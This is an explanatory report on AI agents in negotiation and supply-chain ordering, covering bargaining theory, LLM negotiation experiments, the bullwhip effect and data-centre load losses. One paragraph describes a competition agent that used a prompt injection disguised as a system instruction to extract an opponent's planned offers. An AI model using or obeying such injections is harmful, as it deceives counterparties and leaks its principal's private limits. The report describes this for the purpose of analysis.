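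Cautious programs have done best. In 2025, as in the year before, the winners of both tracks relied more on simple rules about costs and quantities than on elaborate models of their opponents. The Standard winner, AS0, refused to sell below its expected production and storage costs. In OneShot, the 2024 winner was still at the top in 2025, whereas in earlier years every finalist could beat the previous winner. Progress may have resumed since then, at least in the Standard track, since AS0 came only tenth out of 22 on a more recent tournament leaderboard on the website of ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League*.

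None of this tests complementary inputs. According to *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025), the simulator could handle more complicated networks, but the competition uses a simple chain in which each factory turns one product into the next. A program that wins has learned to buy the right amount of one input, but has never had to decide whether to commit to buying a solvent before finding a tanker to carry it.

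## How AI agents bargain over contracts

Once a plant has found a producer with solvent to sell, the two have to agree on a price. Suppose a batch costs the producer $4,000 to make and is worth $14,000 to the plant. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over how to split a surplus of $10,000.

### Why patience decides the split

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining by alternating offers. One party proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Each party's patience is a number *δ* between 0 and 1, and the party values a dollar agreed one round later at *δ* dollars now.

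Neither party should accept less than it could get by waiting. Let *a* be the plant's share of the surplus when it makes the offer, and *b* the producer's share when the producer makes it. The plant only has to offer the producer enough to make waiting pointless, and vice versa:

*a* = 1 − *δ*<sub>producer</sub> × *b*  and  *b* = 1 − *δ*<sub>plant</sub> × *a*

Solving these gives

*a* = (1 − *δ*<sub>producer</sub>) / (1 − *δ*<sub>plant</sub> × *δ*<sub>producer</sub>)

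If both have a patience of 0.9 and the plant goes first, it gets 53% of the surplus and pays about $8,740. If its production line is idle and its patience drops to 0.4, it gets only 16% and pays about $12,440. In theory the seller accepts the first offer in both cases, so nobody waits. A plant that has secured nine of its ten inputs is in this weak position when it bargains for the tenth, unless it has an alternative. If another producer would sell it the same solvent for $9,000, the plant has no reason to pay more.

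### When costs and values are private

The plant usually doesn't know the producer's cost, and the producer doesn't know what the batch is worth to the plant. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining rule can then secure every worthwhile trade if it is uncertain whether the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, both sides take part voluntarily, and no outsider adds money. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points out that a mediator doesn't help unless it subsidises the deal.

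Suppose the cost and the value could each be anything from zero to $10,000, with every amount equally likely. A rule could charge the plant the producer's stated cost and pay the producer the plant's stated value. Both would then tell the truth, because the plant couldn't lower its price by understating its value and the producer couldn't raise its payment by exaggerating its cost. But if the batch costs $4,000 and is worth $6,000, the plant pays $4,000 and the producer receives $6,000, so someone else has to provide the missing $2,000. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives the general reason, which is that each side needs a large enough profit to make honesty worthwhile, and the gains from trade can't cover both profits.

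In this example, the best rule that pays for itself trades only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $2,500, a quarter of the range. The two sides can achieve this by each naming a price in secret and trading halfway between the two prices if the plant's is at least as high as the producer's. In one equilibrium, the plant bids $833 plus two thirds of its value, and the producer asks for $2,500 plus two thirds of its cost. With a value of $6,000 and a cost of $4,000, the plant bids $4,833 and the producer asks for $5,167, so they don't trade, even though the deal is worth $2,000.

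To see how much this costs on average, measure money in units of $10,000 and let *d* be value minus cost. A gain of size *d* has a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average gain from making every worthwhile trade is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gain. The rule misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable. A fixed price of $5,000 would capture only 75% of the possible gain.

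This limit applies to every bargaining procedure, so more capable agents can't get around it if each pursues its own side's interest. Companies can avoid it by making the information less private, for example by letting an auditor check the producer's costs. The problem also disappears if everyone knows that the value is higher than any possible cost, because a price in between then always works. According to the textbook chapter, the theorem can also fail when the parties can vary the quantity.

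### Nine models and 9,840 negotiations

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared the behavior of AI agents with bargaining theory's predictions for ideal players. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether its average demand was 80 units or 40.

A buyer with high demand does best to order 80 units and can expect to sell about 76 of them. Those sales bring in about $4,560, and the 80 units cost $2,400 to make, which leaves about $2,160 for the two sides to share. Both sides knew that a profitable contract existed at either level of demand, so the high agreement rate doesn't show that the agents overcame the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

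Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They gave the agents the profit formulas and both sides' patience, and told them not to accept a loss. Agents could send short messages with their offers and had up to ten rounds. In the 2,160 main negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The other 7,680 negotiations paired different models or changed the set-up.

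| | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Ideal players | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | none |

The agents took more than twice as long as ideal players to reach a deal. Sellers who made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels. An ideal seller would make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, to learn which kind it faced. After discounting for delay at the patience values in the instructions, the agents kept 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% for ideal players. But AI agents finish a round in seconds, so the real loss from delay depends mostly on how long people take to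 review and approve the deal.

The loss-making contracts are a bigger worry. GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's baseline model, made them in 36% of its negotiations, and Alibaba's baseline model did so in 20%. Neither is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Google's baseline model is one, and it made them in only 3%. In about four fifths of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A short program could catch this by comparing the payment with the expected revenue before anyone signs. This check is worth having even with strong models, because 1,440 negotiations between different vendors' flagship models still produced three loss-making contracts.

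### How the vendor and the instructions shift the split

The flagship models differed little in how much surplus they created, but a lot in who got it. Liang and Xu's results imply the following shares for the buyer:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

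Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got the largest share against every seller when it was the buyer, but kept the smallest share against every buyer when it was the seller. Liang and Xu describe Google's Gemini as the strongest model in these mixed pairings, but facing Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, raised Gemini's average as a buyer. A company choosing a model should therefore test it in the role it will play.

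The models bargained in different styles. Gemini typically claimed 82–92% of the surplus in its first offer. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to respond with its cost plus a modest margin. The vendors' overall ranking persisted when Liang and Xu let the models exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't fully explain it. The ranking may come from the models' training data or their later tuning, but the experiment can't separate the two.

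Patience shifted the split in the direction Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less. When the buyer had a patience of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, the buyer got 71% of the surplus, compared with 91% for ideal players. When the values were reversed, the buyer got 40%, compared with 13% for ideal players.

An agent's patience is a number in its instructions, so its owner can choose one that doesn't match the real cost of waiting. For five of the nine models, a patient buyer did better on average by giving its agent a lower number. Perhaps an agent told that delay is expensive wastes less time haggling. However, Liang and Xu told both agents each other's patience. In a real negotiation, a supplier wouldn't know this number and would have reason to doubt any figure the buyer's agent gave.

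### Friendly agents and stolen secrets

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, varied the agents' instructions but ran every agent on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. People from dozens of countries wrote the instructions for a competition held in February 2025. Every agent negotiated against every other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The final count was 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people.

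Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often, but claimed a smaller share of the value when they did. More dominant agents claimed a larger share of the deals they reached. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it did badly even at claiming value. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get the best possible terms, and it did well.

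The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones. In Dylan Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has no alternative. For example, a plant with only one possible solvent supplier can't easily refuse to deal with it for being rude.

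The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation and hid this analysis from the other side. Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, cheated by sending what looked like a system instruction, which asked the other agent to list its offers from first to final and promised that the answer would stay hidden. This is a prompt injection, a message that tricks a language model into treating an opponent's text as an instruction. If a supplier's agent learned the highest price a plant would pay this way, it could charge exactly that. Inject+Voss claimed a lot of value, but its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. That hurt its ranking because the scoring included the other side's satisfaction, which a company making a single purchase might not care about.

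### Stronger agents in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents in trades of real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without asking their owners, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

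Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. They sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals almost equally fair whichever model represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A company might likewise fail to notice that a weak agent was costing it money, especially across thousands of small contracts.

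Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers setting their own asking prices higher. This seems to conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' results, but a sample of 69 people may be too small to detect a modest effect. Opus's advantage fits better with Liang and Xu, who found that GPT-5.2 got better terms than the weaker GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. Across vendors, a model's general ability predicted its share poorly.

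### Procurement agents in use

Walmart uses agents from Pactum, an Estonian-founded company, to negotiate with its smaller suppliers. According to Fortune (2021), the agents handle contracts that are individually too small to get much attention from a large company's negotiators but add up to a lot of money. PYMNTS reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators at scale, and that the terms are binding. Liang and Xu mention Boeing and BP as customers of similar systems.

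People set the limits before the agents negotiate. Chain Store Age reports that in Walmart's pilot, Pactum's analysts first worked out how much each possible term was worth to Walmart. The chatbot then negotiated by itself, and the software automatically entered the results in Walmart's systems. By the definition used here, a deal within those limits has no human planner on Walmart's side. Liang and Xu note that companies often add cost checks, rules for passing difficult cases to staff, and points where a person must sign off, but they left these safeguards out of their own experiment.

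Suppliers are usually still represented by a person. Pactum's *Capture savings* advertises that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its agent to a human negotiator, which implies that people were dealing with the agent. Evidence from negotiations between agents may therefore not apply directly to Walmart's suppliers. Common messaging standards make it easier for both sides to use agents, but a supplier with one contract to renew has less reason to buy an agent than a retailer with thousands.

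Pactum's savings figures are its own claims. Its co-founder told Fortune that large customers gained 2.8–6.8% in profitability from each deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats a later claim that Walmart saved an average of 3% from negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once. To test such claims, Walmart would have to compare these suppliers with similar ones it had not approached. Even if a buyer's savings are real, they may be losses for its suppliers.

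Payment terms are one of the main things Pactum's agents negotiate, and a buyer can gain from changing them whether the supplier gains or loses. Suppose a plant owes a supplier $100,000, due in 60 days. The plant borrows at 5% a year and the supplier at 12%. Paying 30 days early costs the plant about $410 in interest and saves the supplier about $990, so both gain if the supplier gives a $700 discount for early payment. If the plant instead pays 30 days late, it gains about $410 and the supplier loses about $990. The plant could report either change as a saving, but only the first makes the two companies better off together.

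### Large strategic contracts

Even the industry accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgment, according to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026). The laboratory results give no strong reason to disagree, because the games were much simpler than these deals. Liang and Xu's agents knew all the formulas, had to agree on only two numbers, and had no other partners to turn to. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, whereas a chip factory may depend on the same chemical supplier for decades.

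A large contract must also cover what happens after signing. Suppose a solvent producer has to build a $20 million purification unit that only one factory can use. Once the unit exists, the factory could demand a lower price, knowing the producer can't sell elsewhere. The producer will want minimum purchases or penalties in the contract before building. The games ended when the parties agreed, so they can't show whether agents would foresee such problems or write clauses to prevent them.

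Averages are also less useful for a single large contract. A retailer with 2,000 small deals can find out that its agent pays too much and change the instructions, but a factory that signs one ten-year power contract can't. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, patience, model tier, the buyer's demand and who went first together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. The vendor accounts for some of the rest, but a single result can still differ greatly from the average. If a contract creates a surplus of $50 million, a ten-point shift in the split is worth $5 million, enough to pay for extensive human review.

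Some of the findings could still help with large contracts. A program can check a proposed payment against costs and revenue for a contract of any size, and preparation like NegoMate's is useful even if a person negotiates. Liang and Xu also recommend simulating the exact pairing of models before letting an agent negotiate, but a company can do this only if it knows which model the other side will use.

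## Why orders swing as they pass up a supply chain

A company that has a contract with a supplier must still decide how much to order each week. Suppose a dealer sells solvent to chip plants and orders it from a producer, who orders raw material from a refinery, which orders crude oil. In such chains, orders often swing more at each step from the final seller up to the first supplier, which is called the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble noticed that distributors' orders for nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers swung more than customers' purchases, and orders for the chips inside the printers swung even more. Suppliers then need extra stock and capacity for the peaks, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time.

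The usual demonstration is the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships what the customer below has ordered, if there is enough stock, and decides how much to order from the company above, or, at the factory, how much to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Deliveries take weeks, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. In the standard version, consumers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight from then on. This one increase usually causes large swings in the orders reaching the factory.

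### Four causes that don't require mistakes

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) starts with a company that does best to order exactly what it sold in the previous period, so its orders swing no more than its sales. This holds under four conditions: the company doesn't forecast from recent sales, its supplier never runs short, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. The paper drops these conditions one at a time, and each time orders swing more than sales, even though the managers make no mistakes.

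If the company forecasts from recent sales, it raises its forecast after a good week. It then orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra stock to meet the higher forecast.

If each order has a fixed cost, such as hiring a truck, companies order less often and in larger batches. Suppose 20 plants each use about 10 drums of solvent a week, with a standard deviation of 2, and each orders once every four weeks. Their dealer receives orders for an average of 200 drums a week. If exactly five plants order each week, the standard deviation of the weekly total is 9 drums. This rises to 78 if the plants choose their weeks at random, and to 347 if they all choose the same week. According to Lee and colleagues, shared ordering dates are common because many factories run their planning software on a monthly cycle. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

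If the price varies, companies stock up when it is low and order little until it falls again. Price swings would therefore make orders swing too.

The fourth cause is shortages. Suppliers often divide scarce goods in proportion to orders, which gives buyers a reason to exaggerate. If two plants each order the 80 drums they need and the supplier has 100, each gets 50. If one orders 160 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. Once the shortage ends, the exaggerated orders disappear, and the supplier may have expanded for demand that never existed. General Motors avoided this by dividing scarce cars among dealers according to their past sales.

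### How fast the swings grow

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculated how much forecasting alone amplifies orders. In their model, a company keeps enough goods in stock and on order to cover its forecast sales over the lead time. Let *L* be the lead time in weeks and *p* the number of past weeks it averages to make the forecast. Each week the latest sales enter the average and the oldest drop out, so

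order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × last week's sales − (*L*/*p*) × sales *p* weeks earlier

If sales vary independently from week to week, the variance of orders (the square of their standard deviation) compares with the variance of sales as follows:

Var(orders) / Var(sales) = (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

This is a lower bound, because a safety stock that the company adjusts to recent forecast errors can add variation. With a lead time of three weeks and a five-week average, the ratio is at least 2.92. If three companies in a row use this rule and each sees only the orders it receives, the ratios multiply, and the last company's orders have at least about 25 times the variance of sales, or five times the standard deviation.

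Averaging 20 weeks of demand instead of five would lower the bound for three companies from 25 to about 2.4, but the companies would be slower to notice a lasting change.

The table applies the rule to a dealer whose sales rise from 100 to 110 drums a week and stay there.

| Weekly orders | Before | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 6–10 | Weeks 11–15 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | 100 | 116 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
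| Producer | 100 | 126 | 106 | 110 | 110 |
| Refinery | 100 | 141 | 95 | 112 | 110 |
| Refinery, if all three companies forecast from the dealer's sales | 100 | 128 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A 10% rise in sales becomes a 41% rise in the refinery's orders, followed by a drop below the original level. At the refinery, this could easily be mistaken for a boom followed by a slump.

Sharing the dealer's sales figures helps because each company then adds its own adjustment to the true demand, instead of amplifying the adjustments of the companies below it. The three lead times are added together before they go into the formula, so the total of 9 weeks gives 1 + 18/5 + 162/25, or about 11. This is well below 25, but the refinery's orders still vary about 11 times as much as sales because every company adjusts its stock whenever the forecast changes. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest letting one company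 forecast and order for the others, as Procter & Gamble did for the nappies it supplied to Walmart.

### Forgetting what is already on the way

People also make the swings worse by mistake. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) found that players of the Beer Game give too little weight to goods they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is ten cases short orders ten. The next week those cases haven't arrived, so the player is still ten short and orders ten more. Most players blamed the resulting swings on outside events.

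His model of a player's decision is roughly

order = expected sales + *a* × (desired stock − stock) + *b* × (desired goods on order − goods on order)

Here *a* and *b* measure how strongly the player reacts to each gap. If *b* is zero, the player ignores the goods on the way.

Lee and colleagues replied that players don't know what customers will do, so reacting to a surge in orders is reasonable. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by removing all four of Lee's causes. They told 11 teams of students that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely. Orders still swung more at each step up the chain, and players still gave too little weight to goods on order. In a second experiment, letting players see everyone's stock made orders steadier, mainly at the upper end of the chain.

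Orders can therefore swing with or without human error. Software can count the goods on the way, so automation could in principle remove the cause Sterman identified. But better calculation can't remove the four that Lee identified, because in each case the swings come from companies responding sensibly to their situation.

### AI agents play the Beer Game

Long and colleagues gave all four companies in the Beer Game to AI agents. In the best set-up, the agents had a spending limit and could see what customers were buying. A small Qwen model from Alibaba then averaged costs of $652 over 20 weeks, 80% below the $3,207 average of student teams. The same model averaged $728 without either the limit or the customer data. The choice of model mattered most, and the older GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093 without either.

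But the students' average is a poor basis for comparison. It covers 11 teams whose costs ranged from about $696 to $8,785, and the researchers left out a twelfth team that spent $208,920. The median team spent $1,735, so the agents' saving against a typical team was closer to 62%. The best student team spent only 7% more than the agents' average. GPT-5 mini without help averaged $2,142, which is less than the students' average but more than the median.

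Sharing data on customers' current purchases lowered costs for every model tested, by 7% to 38%. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility helped weaker models, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current purchases alone. Sharing figures on stock and goods in transit, which should address Sterman's problem, helped little and often made the swings worse.

### Why identical runs diverge

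Language models generate their answers partly at random, so an agent may order six cases in one run and seven in another. Long and colleagues repeated the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical customer demand each time. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst run.

Long and colleagues call the growth of such differences *agent bullwhip*. They measure it by comparing each company's orders for a given week across all the runs. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, while the factory's varied widely. The differences in a single company's orders also tended to grow from week to week, because an unusually large order changes the stock, the unfilled orders and the goods in transit, which all affect later orders. The differences appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so they came from the agents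 rather than from demand.

A common way to reduce randomness is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the runs still diverged. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy and that extra answers repeat the same faulty reasoning, such as overreacting to unfilled orders.

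This explains why the orders were bad, but not why the runs differed, since the same mistake every time would have the same effect. Their mathematical model explains the differences by the randomness in each order, which voting reduces but doesn't eliminate. If six and seven cases are almost equally common answers, for example, the winner can still change from run to run, and the chain amplifies that variation.

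### Spending caps and further training

Long and colleagues found two remedies that worked better than voting. One was to give each agent a budget equal to twice the total customer demand, which prevents an agent that has run out of stock from placing an enormous order. The other was further training, in which the model played many simulated games and learned to favour orders that led to lower costs than in comparable games. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks.

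| | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The cap is easy to apply and works with models that customers aren't allowed to retrain. But the researchers could set it well because they knew total demand in advance. A real company doesn't know this, and a cap based on last year's sales could stop an agent from responding to a real surge. Some companies already limit changes in orders by contract. Lee and colleagues describe a typical contract in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and is then bound by it. Such a contract lets orders change gradually, which a fixed cap may not.

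The training worked when one shared model learned from the experience of all four companies. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training, which they attribute to the lack of a common goal. However, the best version of the shared training also judged each order by the costs of the company that placed it, so pooling the experience may have mattered more than a common goal. Independent companies may find this approach hard to copy, since they would have to share their data or agree on a common model.

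### Small models that order in bursts

A second game gave less encouraging results. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had AI agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 rounds. In half of the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three rounds. Amar tested three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

When AI models placed the orders, the retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a textbook ordering rule. The supplier's orders varied 13 to 179 times as much as customer demand. Customers were hardly affected, because the chain delivered at least 94% of what they wanted in every game.

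Much of the amplification came from agents running down their stock and then buying a lot at once. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although customers wanted about 12 in every round. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of batching, but the usual reason for it was absent here because placing an order cost nothing extra.

In the game, no company could order more than 60 units in a round or spend more cash than it had. These limits were too loose to do much to steady orders, because 60 units is five times what customers usually bought, and the limits blocked at most 7 of any model's 288 decisions.

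When Amar reran games with the same sequence of customer demand, the results changed a lot. In one game with the fire, the supplier's orders varied 8 times as much as customer demand in the first run and 134 times as much in the second. The retailer's ratio only went from 11 to 14, so small differences at the bottom of the chain had grown on the way up, as in Long and colleagues' experiment. Under GPT-6 Luna, the fire appeared to have almost no effect on the factory's orders in the first set of runs, but appeared to make them vary six times as much in the second. Three demand sequences were too few to tell which result was right.

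In the first round of testing, DeepSeek also failed to give a usable answer to 22 of 288 requests, and the program recorded each failure as an order of zero. In a real supply chain, a supplier might mistake a customer's software fault for a fall in demand.

### A storm warning that raised costs

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested agents that had advance notice of a possible disruption. In the simulated chain, an overseas factory ships through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, the probability changes to 70% or 30%. Any closure begins on day 17 and lasts three days. Orders take four days to arrive, so after the first warning, only those the importer places on day 11 or 12 can arrive before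 a closure.

A simple rule could use the warning to cut the chain's expected cost by about 1%, whereas the AI agents' costs rose. Under the rule, only the importer ordered extra stock, enough to cover half the expected shortage.

| Model running all four companies | Cost in normal weather, compared with the simple rule | Cost the warning added per run | Share of goods on order that the agents took into account |
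|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 17 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 26 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 169 | at most 27% |

For comparison, the simple rule's total cost in normal weather was 593. The increases for Terra and Sol are small enough that they could be due to chance. Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warning than without it on all ten demand sequences tested.

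Every model except Terra ordered roughly two to four times the extra stock that a rule covering the full expected shortage would order. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port doesn't supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock just when it couldn't restock, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled when the port closed. The other chains lost money mainly by holding too much stock. On average, no model gained from the warning, even when the port did close.

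Sonnet's agents also made the same mistake as Sterman's players, who took only about 34% of the goods on order into account. Joo and colleagues recommend testing for this before letting an agent order by itself. A company can check whether the agent orders less when more goods are on the way, and how it reacts to false alarms. Such tests are cheap and don't require access to the model's inner workings.

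### Comparing the results

In normal weather, the agents in the typhoon study ordered more steadily than customers bought, at every company in the chain. In MANGO Arena, orders swung far more than demand. Part of the difference arises because the studies measure swings in orders relative to swings in demand. Customer demand varied from 0 to 8 units a day in the typhoon study but stayed close to 12 in MANGO Arena, so a retailer that alternated between ordering nothing and ordering twice the average would have a ratio of about 2.4 in the first and 16 or more in the second. The typhoon agents also knew the exact range of demand and how likely each number was, so they didn't need to forecast from recent sales. The studies used different models, which may account for some of the rest.

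The studies also compare agents with different baselines. Long and colleagues' agents beat students, but all four models in the typhoon study produced higher costs than a simple rule, even without a storm. In MANGO Arena, the AI-run chains did worse than two simple rules in five of six comparisons. Companies already have programs that follow such rules, so the rules are a more useful comparison than students. Baek and colleagues found that agents can still be useful alongside such programs.

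Students may be a fair stand-in for professionals in the game. Croson and Donohue informally repeated their first experiment with five teams of logistics professionals and got similar results. But at work, a purchasing manager has ordering software, knows the product and can phone the supplier, so neither group's results show how well a company orders in practice.

These results also do not show how the strongest models would do with plenty of time to reason. Long and colleagues got their best results from a model small enough to run on a laptop, and both November studies set the models' reasoning effort to low.

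The games were also short, lasting 12 to 40 rounds. In Long and colleagues' games, differences between runs grew over time, so a year of automated ordering could be less stable than these results suggest. It could also be more stable, if some of the swings come from the agents adjusting to the stock they start with.

Finally, each game had a single product, fixed prices and one company at each stage. The agents therefore had no discounts that would lead them to stock up and no other buyers to compete with in a shortage, so the games left two of Lee's four causes largely untested. A factory that orders ten complementary inputs from suppliers with other customers would face both causes.

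## Many machines reacting to the same event in the same way

A small change in a supply chain can grow as each company passes it on to the next. A disturbance can also grow in a single step if many machines react to it at once. In a correlated response, many separately owned machines do the same thing at the same time because they share a design, setting, model or signal. The 20 plants that all ordered solvent in the same week are a mild example.

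Suppose a region has 100 data centres drawing 40 megawatts (MW) each, and a fault on a power line gives each a 10% chance of disconnecting. The average loss is 400 MW. With *n* sites of *m* megawatts, a probability *q* of disconnecting and a correlation *ρ* between any two sites, the standard deviation of the loss is

*m* × √(*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

The average loss per fault is 400 MW out of a total of 4,000 MW, whether the sites respond independently or identically. If they respond independently, the standard deviation is 120 MW, and a loss above 1,000 MW almost never happens. If they all respond identically, one fault in ten removes all 4,000 MW. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the sites' responses raises the standard deviation to about 400 MW.

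### Three voltage dips in one minute

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, describes what happened next in its *Incident Review*.

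Many short circuits are temporary, for example when a branch touches a line, so circuit breakers disconnect the line and then try to reconnect it. Here the breakers at each end tried three times, but the damage was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The first attempts at the two ends coincided, so the grid had six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original one. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

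Data centres get through such voltage dips with an uninterruptible power supply, usually a set of batteries that takes over instantly. Most battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and after three in a minute they typically switch to backup power until a person reconnects them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. In total, about 1,500 MW of data centre demand disconnected, none of it by the utility's own equipment.

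The counting rule makes sense for a single building, since three dips in a minute suggest that the grid is in trouble. Having breakers try a line several times also makes sense. But nobody had checked how the two would work together. If the breakers had waited 45 seconds longer before their later attempts, there would not have been three dips within any one minute.

### The two waves of July 2026

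At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a wire on another 230-kilovolt line in the area pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. According to the preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), Dominion, the local utility, cleared each short circuit within a twentieth of a second, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW still switched to backup power 24 seconds after the line first opened.

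The grid's voltage then rose because the first group of data centres had disconnected to protect itself. Power lines lose less voltage when they carry less current, and the capacitor banks that prop up the voltage during heavy demand were still connected. The high voltage caused a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect about a minute after the first.

Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. Operators told power stations to produce less and switched equipment to lower the voltage. PJM, the regional grid operator, was back within its balancing limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. It reported no significant effect on reliability but called this the largest event of its kind in its history.

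The published figures for the size of the event differ:

| Measure | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two waves added together | | | 4,069 MW |
| Load in Dominion's zone | 17,448 MW | 13,579 MW | 3,869 MW |
| Load across PJM | 99,984 MW | 96,205 MW | 3,779 MW |

The figures for the waves count only the load that disconnected, while the other two figures are net. If some data centres returned between the waves, or other customers used more power, the net loss would be smaller. Both are plausible, since many battery systems reconnect within seconds and demand usually rises on a July morning. The preliminary findings don't explain the gap. The timings don't quite match either, since PJM's load reached its lowest point almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave.

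In both events, the equipment followed fixed rules with no AI agent involved, and each facility did what its designers intended. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services giving his own views, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Data centre companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their equipment disconnected together.

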